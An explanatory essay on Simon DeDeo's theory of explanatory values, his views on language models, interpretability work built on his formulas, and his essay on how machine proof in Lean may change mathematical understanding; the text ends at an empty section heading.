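# Simon DeDeo on what large language models are and can do

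## Who is Simon DeDeo, and what does he mean by an explanation?

Simon DeDeo is a cognitive scientist who studies how people explain things in everyday life and in science. He works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written and spoken about language models, what proof-writing software may do to mathematics, and how AI may affect trust between people. The record of this work is small, and for his 2023 and 2024 talks it consists mostly of abstracts.

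DeDeo came to the subject from physics, with a doctorate in astrophysics from Princeton. In *Simon DeDeo on How Explanations Work and Why They Sometimes Fail* (2021), the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll introduced him as a former theoretical cosmologist who had moved into a mix of statistics, social science and cognitive science. DeDeo was then an assistant professor of social and decision sciences at Carnegie Mellon and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute. He told Carroll that once he worked on social behaviour, outsiders wanted to know whether he could predict the next war. The physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* helped him see that prediction wasn't the aim of that work. "A lot of time, we ask why rather than what will happen next," he said in *Making Sense of Explanations*, a Carnegie Mellon news article from February 2021 (Kish 2021).

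A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next piece of text, and prediction is exactly what DeDeo was setting aside. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Software cuts a huge collection of text into short pieces called tokens. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that did follow. After enough repetitions the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually train it further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to requests.

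DeDeo's theory of explanation predates ChatGPT by two years. It also begins with probabilities assigned to what happened, but DeDeo then asks which parts of those probabilities people care about.

### Bayes' rule, taken apart

DeDeo developed the theory with Zachary Wojtowicz, then a doctoral student in his lab. Psychologists had found that people judge explanations on many scales at once, such as simplicity and fit to the facts, but Bayesian models of the mind use only one, the probability of the explanation given the evidence. In *From Probability to Consilience* (2020), Wojtowicz and DeDeo propose that the many scales are components of this probability, and they call these components explanatory values.

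They use "explanation" to mean an account of some observable part of the world that gives a probability for each thing that could happen. DeDeo described it to Carroll as a small simulator that projects a possible world onto a screen when you press a button. He admitted that this is an idealisation and that condensed matter physics, for example, doesn't look like it.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E. Multiply the probability H had beforehand (the prior) by the probability H assigns to the evidence (the likelihood), then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If E consists of separate facts e₁, e₂ and so on, the likelihood then splits in two:

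$$\log P(H\mid E)=\log P(H)+\sum_i \log P(e_i\mid H)+\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{\prod_i P(e_i\mid H)}-\log P(E)$$

This is an identity, true of any hypothesis and any evidence. (Wojtowicz and DeDeo use different letters, and they drop log P(E) because it is the same for every hypothesis and can't affect a comparison.)

The sum over single facts is *descriptiveness*, which measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact on its own. A grade point average works this way, since it treats each mark as a separate sign of ability. The fraction is *co-explanation*, which measures how much more probable the hypothesis makes the whole pattern than it would be if the facts were unrelated. DeDeo's example for Carroll was a student who takes both French and neuroscience. The student might happen to like both, or might be majoring in linguistics, in which case each course makes the other less surprising.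 Co-explanation is zero when the facts are independent under the hypothesis, and negative when they tend to exclude each other.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo divide the remaining term, the prior log P(H), into "theoretical values" and "contextual factors". Two of the theoretical values are forecasts of the empirical ones. If the hypothesis is true, *power* is the descriptiveness one should expect, and *unification* is the co-explanation one should expect. Their sum, *precision*, measures how tightly the hypothesis concentrates probability on particular outcomes. A unifying theory can be tested in more ways, because one can check pairs of observations as well as single ones. For example, ten measurable features allow ten single checks and 45 pairwise checks.

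*Simplicity* is the remaining theoretical value, and it comes in several kinds. Parsimony depends on how few causes or parameters a hypothesis needs, and concision on how briefly it can be stated. DeDeo also discussed another measure with Carroll, the length of the shortest computer program that would print the explanation. This is arguably the true measure of simplicity, but no procedure can compute it in general. The contextual factors are what a person already knows about the field. A mechanic who has seen a certain model of Volkswagen fail in the same way for years will suspect that fault first, even without a theory of why it happens.

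Some philosophers object that inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whatever explains the facts best, conflicts with Bayes' rule because a probability can't express explanatory merit. Wojtowicz and DeDeo reply that the probability already includes these merits, and that the decomposition shows where. This seems right for descriptiveness and co-explanation, since both follow from the algebra. The reply is weaker for the theoretical values. Bayes' rule requires a prior but doesn't require a high one for simple or unifying hypotheses, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes recommended minimising precision, on the ground that one should presume as little as possible.

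DeDeo conceded much of this to Carroll. He said that descriptiveness and co-explanation should carry equal weight, but that he and Wojtowicz have no account of the right weights on the theoretical side, only a psychological theory of how people weigh explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which borrows the formulas to assess explanations of what happens inside neural networks, makes the same distinction. It uses "values" for what scientists actually prize and "virtues" for qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true.

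### Two closed shops

An invented example illustrates the terms, using numbers that do not come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo. Two shops on a street are each closed on half of all afternoons. Today both are closed. One hypothesis is a hidden common cause. If the same person secretly owns both shops and usually closes them together, the chance of finding both closed is 0.45. The other hypothesis is coincidence. If the owners are strangers, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Secret joint ownership is rare, so it gets a prior of 0.2 and coincidence gets 0.8. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit is a factor of two.

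| | Common cause | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| Descriptiveness | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Co-explanation | +0.85 | 0.00 |
| Total (bits) | −3.47 | −2.32 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Descriptiveness doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, because each shop, taken alone, is equally likely to be closed under both. The common-cause hypothesis gains 0.85 bits for linking the closures, but it started two bits behind, so it ends with 0.09 against the other's 0.20. Rescaled to add up to one, these are about 31% and 69%.

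If someone overvalues co-explanation and counts it three times, the bonus becomes 2.54 bits and secret ownership becomes the preferred explanation. (The tipping point is a weight of about 2.4.) Three separate afternoons with both shops closed would give the same 2.54 bits, and then secret ownership really would be the better bet. So in this case, overvaluing co-explanation amounts to treating one coincidence as if it had happened three times.

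### How good values produce conspiracy theories

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think something like this happens with conspiracy theories. Such theories account for odd facts that the official story leaves improbable, and they link events that otherwise look unrelated, so they do well on both descriptiveness and co-explanation. They are also highly unifying, since they attribute everything to the hidden plotters. But believers fail to count the theory's complexity against it, or its conflict with what they know about how institutions behave. Connectedness is easy to mistake for simplicity. DeDeo gave the example of a late bus and a broken watch. A malevolent group that arranged both would connect them, but it would be a deeply complicated thing to believe in.

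DeDeo gave Carroll an example for each empirical value. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, planned the attack meticulously but then sped off in a car without licence plates, and a policeman stopped him. A careful plotter is unlikely to do that, so the true account scores poorly on descriptiveness. A theory in which McVeigh was a patsy fits that detail better, but it must also include accomplices and a reason for the police to have kept quiet. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of the paper presents the McVeigh case as an example of co-explanation going wrong. DeDeo's classification in the interview makes more sense, because the problem starts with a single anomalous fact.

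DeDeo illustrated co-explanation with an experience of his own. In a café in Santa Fe, a stranger explained to him the doctrine of the "sovereign citizens", who hold that the US government created a fictitious legal double of every citizen and writes the double's name in capital letters. The man told him to look at his driver's licence. DeDeo's name was in capitals, and for a moment he felt there was something to the doctrine, because a tangle of claims about common law had suddenly connected with an object in his own wallet. But the capitals are just as probable if the licensing office prints everyone's name that way, and once a person remembers this, the doctrine has no fact left to explain.

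On this account, conspiracy theorists reason with the same values as everyone else but weigh them badly. "Where conspiracy theorists go wrong is often in a lopsided aesthetic," DeDeo told the Santa Fe Institute. He doesn't treat every conspiracy theory as a mistake, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that some conspiracies turn out to be real. He also suspects that the problem reinforces itself, because people whose explanations no longer satisfy their friends go online and find others who weigh those values the same way. He told Carroll that people always ask what to do about it, but the theory doesn't predict which interventions would work.

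### Do people use these values?

The 2020 paper is an opinion article that draws its evidence from reinterpreting other people's experiments. Douglas Medin and colleagues (1982) come closest to testing co-explanation directly. They showed participants cases of a made-up disease and asked which of two new patients was more likely to have it. Participants considered both how common each symptom was and whether the new patient's symptoms went together as they had in the earlier cases. The main evidence on simplicity comes from Tania Lombrozo (2007), who asked people to diagnose sick aliens with one disease or with several. Their choices fit a preference for descriptiveness minus a fixed penalty for a more elaborate diagnosis, which is how a prior should behave.

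Unification is a more awkward case for Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory. Sangeet Khemlani and colleagues (2011) offered participants two reasons why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. Either she feared for her antique bathroom rug, or she was obsessive-compulsive. The disorder would connect the nail-painting with much other behaviour that nobody has observed. People tended to prefer explanations like the rug. Wojtowicz and DeDeo take this to show that unification can count as a vice as well as a virtue. That may be so, but their theory mostly doesn't predict whether a value will count for or against an explanation, and it needs to if both are possible.

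DeDeo also mentioned historical evidence from an ongoing project on the journals of the Royal Society in London. He said that contributors at first combined topics almost arbitrarily, and that they began to favour ideas that reliably connect with particular other ideas only around the early 1800s. If this holds up, scientists at least partly learned their taste for unity.

In 2023, Hattersley, Orchinik and colleagues set the two empirical values against each other in *Individual Preferences for descriptiveness and co-explanation in evaluating explanations*. After seeing charts of past cases, 109 students chose between two variants of a virus to explain an alien patient's three symptoms. The full set of symptoms was equally probable under both variants, so the more descriptive variant was always less co-explanatory. Participants picked the more descriptive variant 64% of the time. Their choices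 had no detectable relation to their scores on a questionnaire about belief in conspiracies (r = −0.07).

Taken at face value, this counts against DeDeo and Wojtowicz, whose account suggests that conspiracy believers should lean one way or the other. Hattersley and colleagues are rightly cautious about it. The largest group of participants, 41%, said they had looked for the variant in which symptoms occurred together more often. The design scored this as descriptiveness, because every past patient with two symptoms raised the count for both, although it sounds like a preference for co-explanation. Another reason for doubt is that participants in the sample trial could not choose an explanation that tied the symptoms together. The three symptoms had a joint probability of 0.05 under either variant, compared with 0.175 and 0.125 if they had been independent, so both diagnoses had *negative*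 co-explanation. The theory of conspiracy belief depends on the appeal of explanations that do tie things together.

Marsh and Kleinberg's *Go Big or Go Hoax*, a 2025 study of 400 Americans, compared 40 real conspiracy theories with the standard accounts of the same events. Asked to rate how much each explanation covers on a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the conspiracy theories an average of 32 and the standard accounts 45. So the public doesn't, on the whole, see conspiracy theories as the more sweeping explanations. But participants who rated the conspiracy theories higher for scope also believed them more, and the correlation was strong (r = 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the standard accounts). This is consistent with DeDeo's view that breadth attracts believers, but it could equally be that people who already believe a theory rate it highly on everything. Scope is also only a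 rough stand-in for unification, since an explanation can cover many facts without linking them.

The charge that believers undervalue simplicity has more direct support. *People who endorse implausible conspiracy theories prefer complexity to simplicity* reports two preregistered studies, with 246 and 794 participants, which found that this preference extends beyond conspiracy theories to explanations in general.

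## Does DeDeo think language models reason, understand or explain?

In his known public statements, DeDeo doesn't say outright whether language models reason or understand. In 2021 he discussed the difference between predicting and explaining, and in 2023 he described using models to study how people write. Some of these remarks have implications for how to view the models, but he mostly hasn't drawn them himself.

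### Prediction and explanation in 2021

In a 2021 episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, *Currents 028*, DeDeo said that he and Wojtowicz were excited by machine learning, but that the field had missed something crucial about people. Engineers reward computers for predicting the world well, but people, he said, are terrible at prediction and spend most of their talk making sense of what has already happened. When two friends ask why social media has "gone bananas", they want the past to make sense, and care only secondarily whether their answer predicts anything.

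He then said that if "AI is obsessed with prediction and humans are obsessed with explanation", perhaps he and Wojtowicz could use mathematics, the language of AI, to tell a story about human things. He offered this as a premise for a project about people, and didn't defend the claim about AI. The claim fairly describes how engineers trained many systems of the time, but a network trained only to predict could still develop something inside it that works like an explanation.

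In his interview with DeDeo from the same year, Carroll described a thought experiment that seems directly relevant to language models, though neither man mentioned neural networks. Suppose a black box could give you the outcome of any physical situation, such as the angle at which two billiard balls scatter, but never the theory behind it. Carroll didn't think this would count as a good theory of physics. DeDeo seemed to agree, then asked what the goal of an explanation is and how we would know we had reached it.

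The bluntest version of the contrast comes from the blurb for a Santa Fe Institute podcast episode with DeDeo, not from DeDeo himself. Complexity Digest reposted the blurb in December 2021 as *Simon DeDeo on Good Explanations & Diseases of Epistemology*. It calls understanding and prediction "two different goals at odds with one another" and gives fundamental physics and artificial neural networks as the examples. DeDeo made a weaker claim to Rutt and Carroll, that explaining is a different activity from predicting. Physics is also an odd example of understanding at odds with prediction, because quantum electrodynamics, which DeDeo gave Rutt as an example of a unifying theory, makes some of the most accurate predictions in science.

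### Is a trained network an explanation?

By the definition in the 2020 paper, a language model comes surprisingly close to being one, at least where text is concerned. The logarithm of the probability it gives to a passage of n tokens even splits in the way Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory requires:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i \log P(x_i)+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{P(x_i)}$$

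Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of a token at that position without knowing the words before it. The first sum is descriptiveness and the second is co-explanation. Suppose "pepper" has a 1 in 8,192 chance of appearing at an arbitrary place in a text, but a 1 in 2 chance after "salt and". The context makes it 4,096 times more probable, which adds 12 bits to the second sum. Nearly everything a good language model gains over a table of word frequencies is in that sum, so if the formula were all that mattered, language models would be rich in co-explanation.

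DeDeo hasn't made this argument in any known statement, and he would have reason to resist its conclusion. The model links pieces of text. It makes "salt" and "pepper" less surprising together, but that isn't a hypothesis about why people put both on the table. The simulator he described to Carroll would also have controls, so that "you can see inside the simulator". A language model supplies the probabilities, but so far nobody can see inside it in the way he meant.

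Then there is simplicity. DeDeo discussed with Rutt the Akaike information criterion, a score that many statistics programs print beside a fitted model:

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. DeDeo described the score as a measure of simplicity, though only the first term measures simplicity and the second rewards fit. Judged by parameter count, a large language model is an extremely complex hypothesis. But DeDeo doubted that this was the right measure, and he didn't want any formula to settle the matter: "God forbid we should ever offload our judgments of simplicity to an algorithm". The remark suggests that he would also have objected to letting a language model judge between scientific theories, though he was talking about a statistical score, two years before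 most people had used a chatbot.

A story DeDeo told Rutt seems to me more useful for this question. The physicist David Pines was presenting a theory of spin glasses (disordered magnetic materials) at the Santa Fe Institute when the biologist David Krakauer asked whether there was anything the theory could not explain. Pines said there wasn't, and that this was wonderful. Many of the biologists in the room took it as a sign that the theory had gone badly wrong. Krakauer's question also applies to language models. A network trained only to continue text will continue an astronomy textbook and an astrology column with similar fluency. This makes it a good model of what people write, but its fluency doesn't show which of the two is right about the planets.

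A model can also produce explanations in words. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) discusses models that predict a person's decision and then offer a plausible reason for it. The paper grants that the predictions are useful, but argues that an accurate prediction and a psychologically plausible rationale are not enough to count as an explanation. It lists opposing views, including the pragmatic view that a rationale is an explanation if it helps a user understand or contest a decision. Another is that people's own reports of their reasons are also selective and sometimes made up afterwards.

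That last objection makes it harder to use DeDeo's theory to separate people from machines. According to the theory, bad explanations can satisfy people too, and a model trained on human ratings should get good at producing whatever satisfies the raters. So when readers rate an explanation highly on DeDeo's values, that is only weak evidence that the stated reason influenced the decision. Testing whether it did would require changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the decision changes.

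### Can people explain the network?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by finding the causal steps that turn its input into its output. This might be possible even if the network itself explains nothing, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that whether people can explain a network is connected to whether the network itself explains anything. In their view, a trained network already contains implicit explanations, because learning to generalise has required it to compress regularities of the world into internal structures. They see the researcher's task as uncovering these explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the companion paper in which they develop this view, also proposes a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", roughly that people can come to understand most of what such models do. They left it as a conjecture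 and asked complexity theorists and philosophers to help them state it formally and then prove it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use DeDeo's values for a more practical purpose, as criteria for choosing between rival explanations. For example, two teams had studied networks on the same algorithmic task, and their explanations of the same model seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep Wojtowicz and DeDeo's formulas but change the inputs. The evidence is now the network's behaviour and internal activity, and the hypothesis is a researcher's account of how the network works.

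One popular method looks for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task. Researchers check a proposed circuit by disabling components and seeing whether the circuit still behaves like the full network, and whether it includes parts it doesn't need. This makes the claims causal and easy to test. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge the method poor on both unification and co-explanation, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, and the method doesn't favour explanations in which related tasks share components. They give "induction heads" as an example of such sharing. These components continue repeated patterns, so if B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely the next time A appears. Networks reuse them for many tasks, so one mechanism accounts for behaviours that would otherwise look unrelated, much as the linguistics major accounted for French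 and neuroscience.

Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better on co-explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The same dictionary has to serve for every input, at least within one layer of the network, and this ties the separate explanations together. But researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without much justification. DeDeo had said on The Jim Rutt Show that "simplicity is complex", and here the choice of which kind of simplicity to measure made a practical difference. Researchers usually count active features, which measures parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring the length of the description instead, which is concision, gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary and solved two other problems.

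The method they favour most, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the network will reach at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always gives a tight guarantee, but it takes an enormous amount of computation and explains nothing. A good explanation allows a guarantee nearly as tight with much less computation. In 2025 nobody knew how to make this work for much larger models.

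These assessments are judgements made with a rubric. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't report the co-explanation of any circuit in bits, although their formulas seem suited to it. They also disagree with DeDeo about unification. He told Carroll that it is probably the same as what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as how probable the explanation makes new data that arrive, while they treat unification as only a forecast. I think they are right to distinguish the two, because a conspiracy theory can suggest endless connections without any being borne out. They count fruitfulness, but not unification, among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, although they want the field to pursue unification.

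### What a writer could have said

On 24 May 2023, DeDeo gave an online talk at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which he used language models as measuring tools. In *Possibility Architectures*, DeDeo (2023) says that what we mean also depends on "the things we could have said but didn't". If a colleague calls your draft "fine", the word means what it does partly because they could have said "good" or "excellent". He calls the pattern of such alternatives across a text its possibility architecture. The pattern also has a time dimension, because each choice affects which choices the speaker will meet later.

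For most of the history of linguistics nobody could measure this, since a text records only the words that the writer chose. A language model's next-token probabilities give an estimate of the rest. A standard summary of them is the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Here p(w) is the probability of continuing with the token w. If eight continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If there are only two and one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the writer has hardly any choice left. Calculating the entropy at each word shows how the options widen and narrow through the text. The abstract of the talk mentions "information-theoretic tools" without naming them, so entropy is an example of the kind of measure involved, and DeDeo may have used others.

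He applied the tools to the outputs of three models, but they measure something slightly different in each. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) reads from left to right, so its alternatives are those open to a writer partway through a sentence. Google's BERT (2018) fills in a blank using the words on both sides, so its alternatives are those that fit the finished sentence. ChatGPT's further training also changes what it is likely to say. In May 2023 OpenAI didn't give users ChatGPT's probabilities, so a researcher would have had to ask for many continuations and count how often each appeared.

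DeDeo reported that different kinds of writing have different architectures. He called *New York Times* prose functional and "Bauhaus", with its possibilities arranged in "dense but predictable" ways. Dream journals looked to him more like ill-defined Lévy flights. A Lévy flight is a random path of mostly short steps with an occasional very long jump, which is a reasonable picture of how people recount dreams. He attributed a "Gothic structure" to Cormac McCarthy's novel *Stella Maris* (2022), which consists of conversations between a psychiatric patient and her doctor.

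The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the differences were. GPT-2 may also predict newspaper prose well partly because the web pages it was trained on included a good deal of news. Comparing several models helps with this only to the extent that they were trained on different text. DeDeo attributes the architectures to human causes, including limits on attention and memory, social demands such as empathy and self-censorship, and, in the Goldsmiths version of the abstract, cultural evolution. (The nearly identical abstract for a talk hosted by the Santa Fe Institute leaves out cultural evolution.) A model's probabilities can show where a writer had options, but they can't by themselves show which of these causes determined the choice.

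DeDeo ends the talk's abstract by promising new insights into "what — for now — makes us uniquely human", which is the closest he comes there to comparing people with models. He evidently thought in 2023 that something still set human communication apart, but he didn't claim that it always would. He didn't say what models lacked or what they would have to do to acquire it. He may have meant that people build these architectures for reasons, while the models of the time only reproduced their statistics, though the text doesn't say so. "For now" could equally have been a light remark, made six months after ChatGPT's release.

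DeDeo's method doesn't commit him to a view on whether models understand. To use a model as an instrument, he needs its probabilities to be roughly right, and they could be right whether or not the model understands language. The talk looks more like a continuation of what he told Rutt in 2021 than a change of mind. He hoped then to use the mathematics of AI to say something about people, and this method was a way to do that.

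### After 2023

The obvious place to look for a fuller view is DeDeo's talk of 21 February 2024 at the Princeton LLM Forum, a series on language models and their effects on society and culture. Arthur Spirling, a professor of politics at Princeton, was the respondent. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities lists their topic as "models" on its page *Princeton LLM Forum*, which directs visitors to recordings of the lectures. The center's announcement, *LLM Forum*, describes the speakers and the series but not what either man intended to argue. Two months later, the linguist Tal Linzen spoke at the session on "understanding", with a response from Tania Lombrozo, whose experiments with sick aliens DeDeo's theory draws on.

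The written record doesn't show whether the models that followed GPT-4 changed DeDeo's view. The latest piece in *Nautilus* magazine's list of his work is "Ian and the Limits of Rationality", from September 2021, and no later essay or post on X about the reasoning of newer models has been found. He has since written about AI in mathematics and about its effects on cooperation, which are different questions.

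### A test of GPT-4, and what came after

Some of DeDeo's colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether a language model could reason, but their results are no guide to his opinion. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V on Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (November 2023), Melanie Mitchell, Alessandro Palmarini and Arseny Moskvichev used 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4 received the grids as text, with detailed instructions and a solved example, and got 33% right, compared with 91% for people. A version of GPT-4 that could take images solved only about a quarter of the 48 simplest puzzles.

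Mitchell and her co-authors concluded that GPT-4 lacked robust abstraction at anything like a human level. That was a reasonable conclusion about GPT-4, although people saw the puzzles as pictures while the text model had to recover shapes from rows of symbols. It no longer describes what models can solve. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues returned to the same family of puzzles and found that some newer models matched human accuracy when the grids came as text.

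They also asked the models to state the rule they had used, which brings the test much closer to DeDeo's concerns. Even the best models often gave rules that relied on surface features of the grids, and they captured the intended concept far less often than people did. The pattern partly reversed with images, where accuracy fell sharply but models sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Scoring only the answers would miss both kinds of mismatch between rule and answer. However, a stated rule is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

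Models have since gone well beyond puzzles. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The essay still treats the nature of AI "reasoning" as unsettled. By then, models could clearly solve very hard problems, and the dispute was over how they did it.

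## What does DeDeo expect machine proof to do to mathematical understanding?

In 2022 the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh asked his colleagues to imagine Alephzero, a machine that masters mathematical deduction and then joins the mathematical community. The name plays on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Alexander Gamburd (2026) recalls in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Venkatesh set aside whether Alephzero would reach mathematics beyond human comprehension, because he cared only about its effect on people.

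DeDeo took up the same question in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), which the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published in 2024. The essay is about automated proof construction in general, and language models are only part of it. Most of the argument is about proof assistants such as Lean and Coq, in which a mathematician writes definitions and proofs as code and the computer checks that each step follows from the rules. DeDeo expected people to combine proof assistants with language models and with systems that learn by self-play.

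DeDeo predicts that mathematicians who rely on machine proof tools will have fewer or vaguer experiences of impasse (getting stuck), error (being wrong) and aboutness (knowing what a theorem is about). He doesn't expect any of these experiences to disappear, because mathematicians are too curious to let that happen, and he calls his bleaker scenarios fantasies.

### Getting stuck

Mathematicians tend to value a conjecture that links many questions they already cared about. DeDeo compares this to the appeal, sometimes excessive, of co-explanation. It is hard to say, though, what makes one theorem important to another. A scientist can switch a cause on and off and watch what changes, but nobody can do this with a theorem, because there is no consistent mathematics in which, for example, the number of primes is finite. Every proven theorem "depends" on every other in the trivial sense that if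 one were false, the whole system would be inconsistent.

DeDeo says people learn how much Theorem A matters to Theorem B by trying to prove B, getting stuck, and seeing how A helps. His example is the Langlands Program, a set of conjectured links between number theory and geometry. He has heard that it is central to mathematics and has no reason to doubt it. But he has never tried to prove anything with it, so any praise he gave its depth would be secondhand.

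Software that finds the proof can remove the stage at which a person would have been stuck. The finished code records which results a proof uses, but the list includes many trivial ones, and an efficient proof might scatter the useful part of another result in fragments. A network scientist could calculate each result's "betweenness centrality", which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other results. A dull lemma about the ordering of numbers might score well because many of those paths pass through it. DeDeo imagines a "zombie mathematics" in which people celebrate theorems for their centrality scores, and the name would apply even if the scores agreed perfectly with ideal judgement.

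DeDeo grants that most mathematicians already take the importance of most theorems on trust. So the argument requires only that someone whose testimony they ultimately rely on once got stuck. This makes it weak for old and famous problems, on which generations of mathematicians have got stuck, and much stronger for the new lemmas a machine introduces along the way.

### Being wrong for a while

When DeDeo tried Lean's tutorial problems, he noticed that it rejected his nonsense at once, whereas he could write any nonsense he liked on paper. He sees little to regret in losing errors that come from hubris or tiredness, and compares the software to lane-keeping alerts for lorry drivers. But other errors are productive. In 1924 Solomon Lefschetz published an incorrect proof of what is now called the Hard Lefschetz Theorem, and that proof led to a new field.

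A reviewer of the essay gave DeDeo a more everyday example. A mathematician assumes that some object exists, but suspects that their definition of it is wrong. They use the object to do the hard part of the argument, learn from this what it has to do, and then go back and repair the definition. If they had insisted on a correct definition first, they might never have learned what the object was for.

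DeDeo thinks Lean's "sorry" keyword, which postpones a step, is inadequate because the software won't treat a false step as successful. But a user can state a false lemma, put "sorry" in place of its proof and build on it, and Lean will only give a warning. The reviewer's procedure is therefore possible in Lean, though clumsier than on paper.

DeDeo's deeper reason for valuing error comes from cognitive science. People improve their mental models by making predictions that fail, and failure also directs their attention. If software stops them from being wrong about mathematics, their mental models of it may become vague. As a partial remedy, he suggests that people guess what an automated prover will do with a given input and learn from their wrong guesses.

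The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) takes the opposite view of the same feature. It describes checking and rechecking one's own proofs as an emotional roller coaster, which Lean could turn into a steady climb. How much is lost depends on when mathematicians start using the software, and practice has changed in a way that should ease DeDeo's worry. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how a mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have a paper verified in Lean. Someone who works this way can be wrong on paper for as long as they like before Lean checks the proof.

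In 2023 DeDeo contrasted people, who get stuck, with machines that "simply grind through a mechanical process". That describes a proof checker well, but not a language model drafting an argument in English, because the model can make mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three that had no Lean code.

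### What a theorem is about

The example for aboutness comes from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to write one of the mathematician Peter Scholze's theorems in Lean. The theorem states that certain algebraic objects called Ext groups are zero. Johan Commelin, who worked on the project, pointed out that someone could have cheated, or blundered, by *defining* Ext groups to be zero. Lean would have accepted the proof, and the code would have looked much like Scholze's statement. The team therefore supplied tests that let people check whether the objects in the code behaved as they should.

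For DeDeo, this means matching the ideas Scholze had in mind with a body of code that follows rules. He compares the job to two scientists running experiments on a black box. In Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, students instead discover what their theorem is about by arguing with one another. People can argue about a Lean proof, but it can't respond to their objections. The contrast is less clear for a language model, which can answer a question about a lemma and revise the lemma after an objection. DeDeo wrote that it was unclear what it would mean to reach agreement with a machine, and a model's fluent replies don't settle that question.

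By 2026 Commelin's worry had become practical. Xena reports that OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its theorems, and that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. A harder case is the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that the company Axiom has had its AI prove in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. DeDeo described this kind of indirect reasoning, in which people infer what the code is about from how it behaves.

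Commelin and Jeremy Avigad, whose work DeDeo also draws on, were among seven mathematicians who responded to the OpenAI release with a warning. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but think a rushed one would more likely do lasting damage.

### Glitching

After his warnings, DeDeo ends with a speculation that draws on video game glitches. Players hunt for them, looking for places where a game follows its own rules perfectly but its physics stops matching the world it was meant to imitate. In one game, the chain of a playground swing can launch you into the sky. In another, you can walk through walls if you hold a spoon in front of you.

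DeDeo thinks mathematical definitions might have glitches too, and that people could search for them with a proof assistant. One method would be fuzzing, in which security researchers look for software flaws by trying trillions of random but valid inputs. The search might find objects that nobody designed to capture an idea, which mathematicians could then test and prove things about. He concedes that most mathematical truths "do not add up to much", so the search could also produce a lot of junk.

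Xena gives an example that works as a very small glitch. Someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The rules worked, but the definition missed the intended meaning. The glitch is dull, though, because all anyone can do with it is correct it.

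DeDeo's glitches appear when a proof checker is working correctly, whereas an ordinary software bug can let the checker accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding faults in Lean's core and in other programs that check its proofs. The most famous machine proofs of 2026 weren't glitches either, because they answered questions that people had been asking for a very long time.

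### A proof nobody had read

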